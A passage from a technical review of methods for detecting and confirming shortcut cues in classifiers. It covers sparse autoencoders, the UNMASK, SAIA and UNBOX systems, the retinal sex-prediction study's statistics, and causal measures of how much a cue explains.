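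Some features were also narrower than their names. One that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. Another separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, but the language model that named the features labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". Even a sensible name doesn't show that the network learned anything, since Heap and colleagues, cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, report interpretable features in language models with random weights.

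In the same study, one sparse feature separated human texts from ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers checked the texts and found that the AI ones more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A detector trained on these data could learn that recording artefact instead of style. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes building detectors from sparse features so that people can inspect them.

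Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. They conclude that the simple method could have found the artefact. It probably could have, but when they ran it they already knew from the sparse feature what to look for.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the negative and positive results concern different tasks. They say sparse autoencoders may be worse at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Peng and Movva also led the work on HypotheSAEs, so they have a stake in the argument. Their argument fits most of the evidence, although Marks and colleagues used sparse features to remove a cue they already knew about.

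### When it is worth looking inside

All of these methods except HypotheSAEs need access to the network's activations, which an outside auditor may not have. Even investigators with access should usually start by changing the suspected cue in the input, if that is easy to do. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, only had to erase and paste a tag. Internal methods are more useful for a property such as gender in a biography, which may affect names, pronouns and many other words.

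If the investigator can name the cue, a concept vector needs few example pictures. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine to show that a network associated dumbbells with arms. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues give little reason to train a sparse autoencoder when the cue is already known.

Sparse features are worth the extra work when a network succeeds and nobody can say why, as when networks predict a patient's race from chest X-rays. But someone must still interpret the features, and radiologists who cannot see the difference in the images may not recognise it in a feature either. An investigator could still set a feature to zero without knowing what it represents and measure how much the network's AUC falls, using random features as a control. If only that feature mattered, the investigator would know where in the network the cue was, and could look for X-rays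 that activate the feature strongly but otherwise differ as little as possible from X-rays that do not.

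## Letting language models propose and test cues

Movva and colleagues used a language model only to describe features that an autoencoder had already found. In newer systems, language models do more of the investigation, including suggesting cues, designing tests for them and revising the cues that fail. This makes it easy to try hundreds of candidates, but these systems test only the cues that the language model suggests.

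Earlier automatic methods started from the data or from the classifier's mistakes. The simplest ones count which single words occur with which label. GEORGE (Sohoni and others) groups examples by their activations in a trained classifier, but Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the groups have numbers instead of descriptions. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that extracts keywords from the captions of misclassified pictures. If "water" is common in the captions of land birds that a classifier took for waterbirds, the classifier may be relying on the background. Searching the errors works only if the data contain exceptions to the shortcut. The photographer's tag caused few errors on the horse classifier's own test set, because hardly any pictures without a horse had the tag.

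### Rules that a program can run

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to find cues in text classifiers. Their main test used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI's pairs of premises and hypotheses. The search for candidates has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern it writes a one-line Python rule that is either true or false for any pair.
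2. The software runs each rule on the batch it came from. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the results fit the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules.
3. The software merges rules that have similar descriptions and mostly apply to the same pairs.
4. It tests whether each rule is associated with a label in 70% of the pairs, then repeats the test on the other 30%. A rule has to pass both times, after a correction for the number of tests, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
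5. It ranks the survivors by the strength of the association, how often the rule applies and how often it points to the right label, and keeps ten.

GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns, and 172 distinct rules reached the statistical tests. The researchers used rules to check for patterns because language models are unreliable at doing so. In 93.9% of cases, Qwen3 agreed with a program about whether a pattern was present, but agreement was only 84.8% when the pattern combined or negated simpler conditions.

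One of the ten rules concerns negation. In their introduction, Ravuru and Srivastava give the word "never" an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, but their tables assign that figure to a rule covering 21 words, including "never", "no", "not" and "didn't". The rule is true for 31.6% of contradictions, which implies that it is true for about 13.9% of the other pairs:

odds ratio = (0.316 / 0.684) / (0.139 / 0.861) ≈ 2.86.

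So far this shows only that negation predicts the label.

### Editing the cue out

To test reliance, GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the rule becomes false while the correct label stays the same. The software runs the rule to check that the cue has gone. Qwen3 then labels the new pair without knowing what the label should be, and a mismatch sends the edit back for another attempt. For each accepted edit, the researchers measure

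Δp = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair),

where *p* is the classifier's probability for the label *y* that the cue predicts. If BERT's probability of contradiction falls from 0.90 to 0.82, Δp is −0.08. They count a cue as confirmed if the average fall is more than 0.03 and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

For the negation rule, they had 421 edited pairs, on which BERT's probability of contradiction fell by an average of 7.9 percentage points. They confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa.

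| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Change for BERT, in points | Edited pairs | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter text | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all the different words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Any of 21 negation words in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
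| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one of the two texts | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
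| Words such as "all" or "never" in both texts, but negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

UNMASK's nine confirmed rules cover only about three kinds of cue. Three rules measure word overlap, five concern negation or absolute words, and one concerns length.

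The cue in the last row has the highest odds ratio, and neither model seemed to use it, but the evidence for both findings is weak. The odds ratio comes from the held-out 30%, where the reported percentages imply that the rule applied to only about six pairs, five of them contradictions. The edit test had only 27 pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points was nearly as large as the one for the negation rule. The researchers estimate that a test this small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting such an effect, so BERT may well rely on this cue too.

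The edits also isolate the cues less cleanly than the table suggests. When several cues occur in one pair, GPT-4o removes them together, so the effect measured for each cue includes the effects of the others. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are upper limits. When the task was to classify comments as toxic or harmless, removing interjections along with other cues lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points. When GPT-4o removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant.

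An edit can also remove the listed words without removing the property they stand for. In the researchers' example, a hypothesis about temples in Nepal says that "no one knows" a building style. The edited version says the temples "cannot" use it because it is "unknown". The instructions to GPT-4o forbade such substitutions, but "cannot" is not among the 21 listed words, so the software recorded the negation as removed. If BERT relies on negation in general, this kind of edit makes the effect look smaller than it is.

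Some edits may have changed the correct label. A human reviewer read 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that five had not fully preserved it, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and BERT correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 80 points for each of them, the average would fall by 8 points even if BERT did not use the cue. The actual failures were borderline, so their effect was probably much smaller. RoBERTa's results on the same edits provide a partial check. For the three cues confirmed only on BERT, RoBERTa's probability fell by less than 3 points, so changed labels are unlikely to explain BERT's falls of 7 to 10 points.

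UNMASK's test measures whether a classifier relies on a cue, so a person still has to decide whether the cue is a shortcut. Insults such as "idiot" are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, yet removing them, along with other cues, produced the largest fall, 66.8 points. This contradicts the researchers' reading of the film review results, in which UNMASK confirmed no sentiment words. They took that as a sign that the test rejects legitimate cues, since sentiment words are what the task is about.

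### An agent that experiments on image models

Li and colleagues built SAIA, which uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an agent. The agent writes short programs, sees their results and decides what to run next. It can send images to the classifier and read the scores, retrieve the 15 highest-scoring pictures from ImageNet, generate new pictures from a written description, and edit existing ones. An investigation proceeds as follows:

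1. The agent looks at high-scoring pictures and lists hypotheses, such as "the classifier prefers teddy bears in educational settings".
2. It generates or edits pictures to test each hypothesis, reads the scores and revises the list until it reaches a conclusion.
3. A separate copy of the language model receives the conclusion and writes 20 descriptions of pictures. All of them contain the object, but only ten contain the suspected cue.
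4. An image generator draws the 20 pictures, and the classifier scores them.
5. If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise the agent receives the pictures and scores, proposes other explanations and starts again.

In the teddy bear example, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest in the fourth step, whatever the setting, so the agent dropped "educational settings" and tested interaction with a child instead. Most investigations took two to four rounds, and Li and colleagues set a limit of ten. Ten rounds cost about $3, at 10 to 20 minutes each. On models with planted cues, SAIA did better than agents without the self-evaluation step.

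The team then applied SAIA to two widely used models. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption, such as "A picture of a scientist". YOLOv8 finds objects in pictures, and the team used a version trained for self-driving cars. After SAIA had identified a cue using generated pictures, the team checked it on real photographs with and without the cue.

| Model and object | Cue named by SAIA | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
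|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The effects on CLIP were small. In real photographs, a classroom raised the average score for "teacher" by 0.02, and the cue that SAIA named for wine glasses raised the score by 0.01. CLIP's scores fall in a narrow range, so small differences may matter, but the researchers don't report how much the scores varied or how many photographs they used. Using context is also reasonable here, because a teacher in a park looks like anybody else, and a person would look for a classroom too. Li and colleagues say that SAIA is meant to reveal such dependencies, not to judge whether they are harmful.

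The result for pedestrians is more worrying, because a car has to detect people who cross elsewhere. The gap in real photographs is large, but the comparison doesn't show that the crosswalk caused it. People on crosswalks are probably closer to the camera and less often hidden behind parked cars than people in other street scenes. The self-evaluation has the same weakness, since it compares two sets of newly generated pictures that may differ in many ways. A better test would be to paint out the crosswalk in real photographs, leave the pedestrian untouched and measure the change in YOLOv8's score.

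### Searching with nothing but probabilities

Many companies offer a classifier only as an online service that returns probabilities. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, present a method for auditing such a model without its weights, its training data or any real pictures. For a chosen class, UNBOX searches for the description whose picture gets the highest probability:

1. Start with a neutral description, "a picture of a random object", and have an image generator draw it.
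2. Send the picture to the classifier and record the probability *s* of the chosen class.
3. Calculate the trend, T = s − s̄, where s̄ is a moving average of the earlier probabilities that gives recent ones more weight. Also calculate how far *s* is below a target, usually 0.01.
4. Convert both numbers into stock sentences, because a language model can't follow a gradient but can follow written advice.
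5. One language-model agent uses this advice to suggest changes, and another rewrites the description in at most 20 words.
6. When a description reaches the target, split it into words, draw a picture for each word alone, and keep the five words that score highest.

For example, if the moving average is 0.002 and the new picture scores 0.006, the trend is +0.004 and the picture is 0.004 below the target, so the advice is to continue in the same direction. If the score is low and isn't improving, the advice is to try a different subject or setting.

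The search ends when the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the chosen class, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so the longest searches take a little over four hours per class.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet50 and a transformer. In the ResNet50, pictures of water, waves or sea animals often activated the "snorkel" class, and outdoor sports scenes activated "baseball player". In the transformer, scenes of people typing activated "space bar" whether or not the key was visible, and straight edges activated "horizontal bar".

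If a picture of the sea without a snorkel gets a high probability for "snorkel", the sea is enough to produce that answer. This does not show that the classifier needs the sea to recognise a snorkel in an ordinary photograph. An auditor could test that through the same online service by submitting photographs of snorkels on a beach towel or a shop shelf. The low target is another reason for caution, because a word can make the list even if its picture gets a probability of only a few percent.

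The researchers' main score compares the five words for each class with the class name. UNBOX scored 0.64 for ResNet50 and 0.49 for the transformer, while random words scored 0.03. CLIPDissect, which needs the model's weights and a set of pictures, scored 0.77 and 0.27. These figures show that the search usually ends up near the right subject, but we can learn little about shortcuts from them. Carnemolla and colleagues point out that a low score may mean the classifier uses something other than the named object. It may equally mean that the search failed.

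They also looked for shortcuts in Waterbirds, a set of pictures of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water. They started from "a picture of a bird" and had a vision-language model describe the pictures that scored highly. The descriptions yielded "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for land birds, which fits the known shortcut. They then used these words to sort the training pictures into groups and trained a new classifier with extra weight on the worst-performing group. Accuracy for that group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training. This step needed the training data, so an outside auditor could not repeat it.

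The words may come partly from the image generator. A generator prompted for a duck will often add a pond, because most photographs of ducks include water. UNBOX could therefore return "water" even for a classifier that ignored the background. Running UNBOX on a classifier trained with each kind of bird equally often on land and water would show how much of the result comes from the generator.

### What an automatic search tends to miss

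The cues a language model proposes depend on its training and instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava write that UNMASK "independently rediscovers" known biases in MNLI, but researchers had published those biases years before GPT-4o existed, and its training data probably included descriptions of them. The instructions to GPT-4o also give word overlap and length ratios as examples of things a rule may measure, and four of the ten final cues are of those kinds. Repeating the search with another language model, gpt-oss-120b, produced a similar list. This shows that the search doesn't depend on GPT-4o, but the second model received the same instructions and was probably trained on much of the same literature.

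A language model's suggestions can still be better than simple statistics. In the toxicity data, the ten single words most strongly associated with the label were all insults. UNMASK's rules also included words for six of the eight religious, racial and other groups that human annotators had marked, although GPT-4o had not seen their annotations.

SAIA also favours familiar cues. Its instructions list types of bias to consider and give a preference for surfboards on beaches as an example. SAIA did worse when the planted cue went against a stereotype, and Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations narrowed the hypotheses it proposed. Investigators can reduce this problem by starting from measured differences, as HypotheSAEs does with sparse features.

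Image generators add their own associations. SAIA's generator almost always drew a man when given the prompt "a person wearing a tie". If a tie detector relied on the wearer being a man, the agent would rarely see a low score and might miss the cue. Li and colleagues tested this with such a detector by varying how often the generator drew a man. SAIA found the cue at every setting, but needed more rounds when nearly all the pictures showed men. This is reassuring for a bias that the agent can correct by writing "woman" in the description, but a generator's biases in lighting or camera angle would be harder to notice.

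A more basic limitation is that some cues are hard to put into words. UNBOX failed on ImageNet's "howler monkey" class, where many photographs show dense leaves with subtle textures and shapes. Changing the description hardly affected the probability, so the search kept going back and forth. UNMASK can't express a topic or a writing style as a short rule. The same problem would arise with the fine-grained detail that lets a network recognise race in chest X-rays. An agent would probably suggest bone density or body build, because those have names, and a general image generator may not draw X-rays accurately enough to test either.

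A model that checks another model's work may make the same mistakes. UNMASK uses language models from two companies to reduce this risk. On a set of pairs chosen because people disagreed about them, Qwen3's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time. SAIA's test pictures are made from descriptions written by another copy of the model that proposed the cue. The classifier's scores are real measurements, but if the model describes every classroom as having a whiteboard and rows of children, we can't tell from the pictures which of these affects the scores. A person should therefore check a random sample of the edits or pictures before accepting a cue.

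## Confirming a candidate cue

A candidate cue starts as an impression, such as "the network seems to go by the blood vessels", whether a person or a language model suggests it. Investigators can turn it into a tested claim in six steps:

1. Define the cue so that anyone can measure it without the network. "More prominent vessels" is too vague, but "the share of the visible retina that vessels cover" will do.
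2. Write down every hypothesis, including the direction of the expected difference, before measuring anything.
3. Test them all on data that played no part in training the network or suggesting the hypotheses.
4. Retest the survivors on further new data, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Alter the cue in the input and measure how the original network's output changes.
6. Make an equally large edit that leaves the cue alone, and compare the two changes.

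The first four steps can show that a cue predicts the label, but only the last two test whether the network relies on it. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) took the first four steps for a network that predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but they don't report taking either of the last two.

### From pictures to fourteen hypotheses

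The team further trained VGG16, an image network already trained on everyday photographs, on 3,306 photographs of healthy retinas. They excluded diseased eyes because a disease that is more common in one sex would have given the network a shortcut. They also split the data by patient. On new patients, the network's AUC was 0.658 for the public ODIR collection and 0.728 for photographs from Vancouver General Hospital. A network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

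The researchers then looked at Guided Grad-CAM maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. These maps are poor evidence, since Adebayo's team found that they hardly change when a network's weights are replaced with random ones. The researchers also looked at versions of a photograph that software had altered step by step to raise the network's score for one sex. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

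These pictures suggested 14 hypotheses:

- Men's optic discs are larger, brighter and sharper at the edge, with a darker surrounding ring (four hypotheses).
- Vessels cover more of the retina in men, in the whole photograph, in each quarter of it and in the central area called the macula (six).
- The vessel-free zone around the fovea is smaller in men (one).
- Men's vessels form a network with more nodes, more branches and a greater total length (three).

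Delavari and colleagues turned each hypothesis into a measurement that doesn't involve the sex-predicting network. Separate software traced the vessels, and an ophthalmologist supervised the outlining of the disc. Because cameras differ in their angle of view, the team scaled some measurements by *d*, the distance from the disc to the fovea. The scaled area of the disc, for example, is

Ā = A / d²,

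where *A* is its area in pixels. If one camera magnifies everything twofold, *A* and *d*² both become four times as large and Ā stays the same. For the ring, the team shifted every photograph to the same average brightness, then averaged the brightness from the edge of the disc out to 1.4 times its radius.

### What chance produces in fourteen tests

The team first tested the hypotheses on an exploration set of 100 new photographs, half of them from men, without correcting for the number of tests. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real difference. With no real differences at all, 14 independent tests would produce 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 false positives on average, and the chance of at least one would be

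1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

The team counted nine of the 14 differences as significant. The measures are correlated, since an eye with more branches also tends to have more nodes and a greater total length. One unusual sample can therefore produce several false positives together, whereas independent tests would almost never produce nine. The published table has ten P values below 0.05 rather than nine, including one of 0.028 for vessel coverage of the macula, which the team did not retest.

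Delavari and colleagues kept the exploration set small on purpose, so that only the largest differences would pass. As a result, the hypotheses that failed are not refuted. If *d* now stands for the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and each group has *n* photographs, the test statistic is

t = d √(n/2).

With 50 photographs per group, *t* is 5*d*. In a one-sided test, *t* has to exceed about 1.66, so *d* has to exceed 0.33. A real difference of 0.25 would pass only about one time in three, when the sample happened to exaggerate it. Differences that pass a small first test therefore tend to be smaller in the second.

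### The retest on 400 photographs

All nine differences shrank in the verification set, which had 200 photographs from each sex.

| Measurement | *d*, 100 photographs | *d*, 400 photographs | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Number of branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Darkness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
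| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Area of the disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | 0.404 |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | 0.416 |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |

Five differences passed. The difference in branches fell from 1.07 to 0.27, which is more than selection would usually cause, so the two sets may have differed in some other way. According to the study's preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), the women in the first set were about three years older than the men, while the ages in the second set were nearly equal. If older eyes show fewer vessels, the age difference would have widened the gap in the first set, though probably not by much.

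The correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones below 5%. It ranks the P values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one in position *k* by 9/*k*, where 9 is the number of tests. The P value for nodes, ranked first, rises from 0.0015 to 0.014, and the one for coverage of the upper quarter, ranked fifth, rises from 0.027 to 0.048. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every P value by 9, would have left only nodes and branches significant.

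The evidence for the five depends on two other choices. The published P values fit one-sided tests, which are defensible because each hypothesis named a direction in advance. Two-sided tests would double the P values, and total length and coverage would then fail. The tests also treated every photograph as independent, although the 400 photographs came from 297 people. If 103 of those people supplied both eyes, and the measurements of a person's two eyes had a correlation of 0.5, every *t* would fall by about 11% and the same two differences would fail. With both changes, none of the five would pass.

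The two sets also seem to share five people, since the preprint lists 75 people in the first set and 297 in the second but only 367 in total. Five people can hardly have changed the result, but dividing the data by person would have prevented any overlap.

A difference that passes may still have an uninteresting cause. Delavari and colleagues checked whether mild abnormalities beside the disc explained the darker ring in men. When they removed the photographs with these abnormalities, *d* fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and the P value rose to 0.053, which is roughly what a smaller sample would produce. Ethnicity, which the data did not include, could also matter because pigmentation affects the colour of the retina. The group's later study of diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), matched men and women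 on ethnicity as well as age.

### Teaching the cues to ophthalmologists

The team next tested whether people could learn the differences. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs saw pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and picked the man's. After about 15 minutes of training, made up of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they took the test again.

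| Group | Before training | After training | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% | 2.63 |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% | 2.28 |

The AUC measures how often the man's eye is correctly picked from a pair, so the ophthalmologists' final score corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. The network's AUC was about the same on ODIR and higher on the hospital photographs.

A *d* of 2.63 sounds enormous, but here it is the average gain of 14.3 percentage points divided by the spread between people's scores, about 5.4 points. Each score is based on 100 answers. If everyone had a 66% chance of getting each pair right, luck alone would spread their scores by

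√(100 × 0.66 × 0.34) ≈ 4.7 points.

A longer test would reduce this spread and so increase *d*, even if nobody had learned any more. The gain of 14 points is therefore the more useful figure. The *d* of 2.63 can't be compared with the values of 0.2 to 0.3 for the retinal measurements, because those are relative to the spread between eyes.

The experiment shows that people can learn to do the task, but not that they did it with the five confirmed differences. By the formula used earlier for the X-ray patches, a *d* of 0.30 gives an AUC of Φ(0.30/√2) ≈ 0.58, so someone counting nodes would be right on only about 58% of pairs. If the five differences were independent, their combined *d* would be the square root of the sum of their squared *d* values, or 0.55, which gives an AUC of 0.65. Four of the five describe the same vessels, so the real AUC is probably lower.

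The trainees did slightly better than that. They may have judged the vessels better than the software did, or the test pairs may have shown the differences more clearly than the verification set. The trainees may also have learned something else from the feedback. A control group given the same practice without the presentation would have separated the effect of the feedback from that of the named cues.

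The trainees performed about as well as the network, and Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having adopted all the knowledge drawn from it. But the trainees and the network could get equal scores while using entirely different cues. A better test would be whether they make mistakes on the same eyes.

### The missing link to the network

The statistical tests compared men's eyes with women's eyes and never used the network's output, so they don't show that the network relies on the confirmed differences. The preprint claims that these differences are "used by the CNN model" (a convolutional neural network, the type of image network the team used) because the hypotheses came only from the network. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) repeats the claim that the research "opens the black box of AI". But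 even a misleading picture can prompt someone to measure something that really differs between the sexes. Another team had already found many sex differences among about 40 measurements it chose from clinical knowledge.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which standard analyses of brain scans seemed to find social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper argues that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives. The retinal team could have done this with the network it had trained on shuffled labels. Observers could have written hypotheses from both networks' pictures without knowing which network each picture came from. If both sets of pictures had suggested thicker vessels in men, the hypothesis would have come from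 the method or the observers, not from anything the network had learned about sex.

The age difference between the datasets is another reason for doubt. The preprint gives an average age of 82 for the Vancouver patients in the network's development data and 57 for those from ODIR, but 43 for the people in the exploration and verification sets. A difference between men's and women's eyes at 43 may be smaller or absent at 82, in which case the network would have been less likely to learn it.

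The team has published the network's outputs and the retinal measurements. For photographs included in both, anyone can check whether eyes with more nodes get higher "male" scores. A clear association would make it more plausible that the network uses the vessels, though the network might instead be using something correlated with them.

### Altering the cue, with a control edit

The ring around the disc would be the easiest of the five cues to alter. An investigator could darken it in every verification photograph by 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about one standard deviation, and record the change in the network's score for "male". The control would be the same darkening of a region of equal area elsewhere on the retina. The estimated effect of the cue is

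effect = (average change after the cue edit) − (average change after the control edit).

If the score rose by 3 points for the ring and 2 points for the other region, only 1 point would be specific to the ring. The other 2 points would be a general response to dark patches or to editing.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches between X-rays as a control of this kind. They also moved the collarbones to the top edge of an X-ray, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The matching control would be to move another band of the picture the same distance.

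Two edits can cover the same area and still change the image by different amounts, so the control should also match the total pixel change and leave similar seams. If a generative model makes one edit, it should make the other too. The vessels would need more care than the ring, because reducing the number of branches would mean erasing some and filling the gaps with plausible background. The control would be to erase and refill strips that contain no vessels.

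People should check the edits before running the network on them. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used 555,000 human judgements to check 48,000 pairs of artificial faces, including whether the two faces in a pair still looked like the same person. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of disease to normal chest X-rays. Its developers discarded edited images that readers had judged unrealistic or in which an unintended disease had appeared. They also converted each model's probabilities to percentiles, so that they could compare models that use different probability scales, and reported the median change.

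An average can also hide an effect. If darkening the ring raised the score by 5 points in half the eyes and lowered it by 5 in the rest, the average change would be zero even though the network clearly responded. *CEBaB* (2022) therefore defines the effect of a change for a single input as well as on average. Investigators can plot the individual changes, or average the absolute changes and compare the result with the same figure for the control edits.

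### Three measures of how much a cue explains

Once a cue has passed these tests, the next question is how much of the network's success it explains. Three common measures can give very different results.

In an invented example, a network scores eyes for "male" using only their vessels. It gives 0.8 if the vessels are rich and 0.2 if they are sparse. Of 100 men and 100 women, 80 men and 20 women have rich vessels. In both sexes, the ring around the disc is dark in 90% of eyes with rich vessels and 10% of those with sparse vessels, so 74 men and 26 women have a dark ring.

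| Measure | Vessels | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's own AUC | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Share of the variation in the network's scores that the cue explains | 100% | 64% |
| Change in the score when the cue is altered | 0.60 | 0 |

The first row uses the formula given earlier for the X-ray view, ½(1 + p − q), where *p* and *q* are now the shares of men and women who have the cue. The second row is the squared correlation between the cue and the scores. The ring matches the vessels in 90% of the eyes, which gives a correlation of 0.8 and a squared correlation of 0.64.

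The network doesn't use the ring, but an investigator who had thought only of the ring would be misled into thinking it does. The ring appears to predict sex almost as well as the network, whose AUC is 0.80, and it explains nearly two-thirds of the variation in the network's scores. The cue's own AUC is calculated without the network. The share of variation is calculated from the network's scores, but it can't distinguish a cue the network uses from one that merely occurs alongside such a cue. Ludwig and Mullainathan's figure of 22.3% for known facial traits is also a share of variation.

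Comparing only eyes with the same vessels would expose the mistake, because the score would be the same for dark and pale rings. But the investigator would have to think of measuring the vessels. *CausaLM* (2020), which estimates the effects of concepts on text classifiers, calls such variables control concepts and acknowledges that choosing them depends on the researcher's model of the world.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the third measure a formal definition,

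CaCE = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ],

where *f*(I) is the classifier's output for an image and E is the average over images. The term do(C = 1) means that somebody makes the cue present, as opposed to selecting images that already have it.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a real network that learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, so colour alone had an AUC of 0.90. With enough training data, the network learned not to use colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. The TCAV score for colour was still 1.0, the maximum. They suggest that the correlation between colour and orientation caused this misleading score. TCAV also doesn't measure the size of an effect, which may have contributed.

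The same problem affects audits of commercial software. An earlier study tested three face-analysis systems on photographs of members of six national parliaments and found that they misclassified the gender of dark-skinned women most often. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, noticed that almost no light-skinned women in those photographs had short hair, so skin colour and hair length were correlated. They trained two classifiers and found the same pattern of errors on a similar set of photographs.

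The researchers then generated grids of artificial faces in which skin tone, hair length and other attributes varied separately, and had people rate them. They found that errors on these faces depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but found no bias due to skin colour. The team worked at Amazon Web Services, which sells face-analysis software, and did not run the experiment on the three commercial systems. Even if hair length explains those systems' errors too, they still made more errors on dark-skinned women. The experiment is more useful for deciding how to fix a classifier, since adding photographs of women with short hair may help more than adding photographs of dark-skinned women with long hair.

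A cue's contribution to the gap in average score between two groups depends on both how much it changes the score and how much more common it is in one group. In the invented example, the average score is 0.68 for men and 0.32 for women, a gap of 0.36. Altering the vessels changes the score by 0.60, and rich vessels are 60 percentage points more common in men, so the vessels account for 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, the whole gap. A watermark that raised the score just as much but appeared on only 2% of the men's photographs and none of the women's would account for 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012.

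The third measure can still go wrong if a generator changes more than the cue, as Goyal and colleagues warn about their own generative model. A generator used to darken the ring might also add vessels, and the network's score would rise. Investigators who define their cues as measurements can catch this by measuring the vessels again in the edited photographs.

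## Whether the cue holds across networks, datasets and people

The tests in the previous section confirm a cue for one network and one collection of data. An investigator who wants to claim more has to answer three separate questions:

1. If developers repeat the training with another random seed, does the new network use the cue?
2. Do networks of other designs use it?
3. Does the cue still predict the label in other places, with other devices and among other people?

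The seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If only some seeds lead to networks that use the cue, the cue may be real, but it explains only those networks' predictions. If one network design uses the cue and another doesn't, the first probably extracts it more easily. If the cue doesn't predict the label in other datasets, it is tied to the original dataset, even if every network trained on that dataset uses it. For example, any classifier could learn the photographer's tag from the horse pictures, but the tag wouldn't help it recognize horses in another photographer's pictures.

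The best way to answer the third question is to measure the cue directly in new data. A drop in the network's accuracy is a poorer guide, because a new camera may record the cue in a form the network can't extract.

### Equally accurate networks that rely on different cues

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same error on held-out data from the same source. This is a problem when those networks behave differently on other data.

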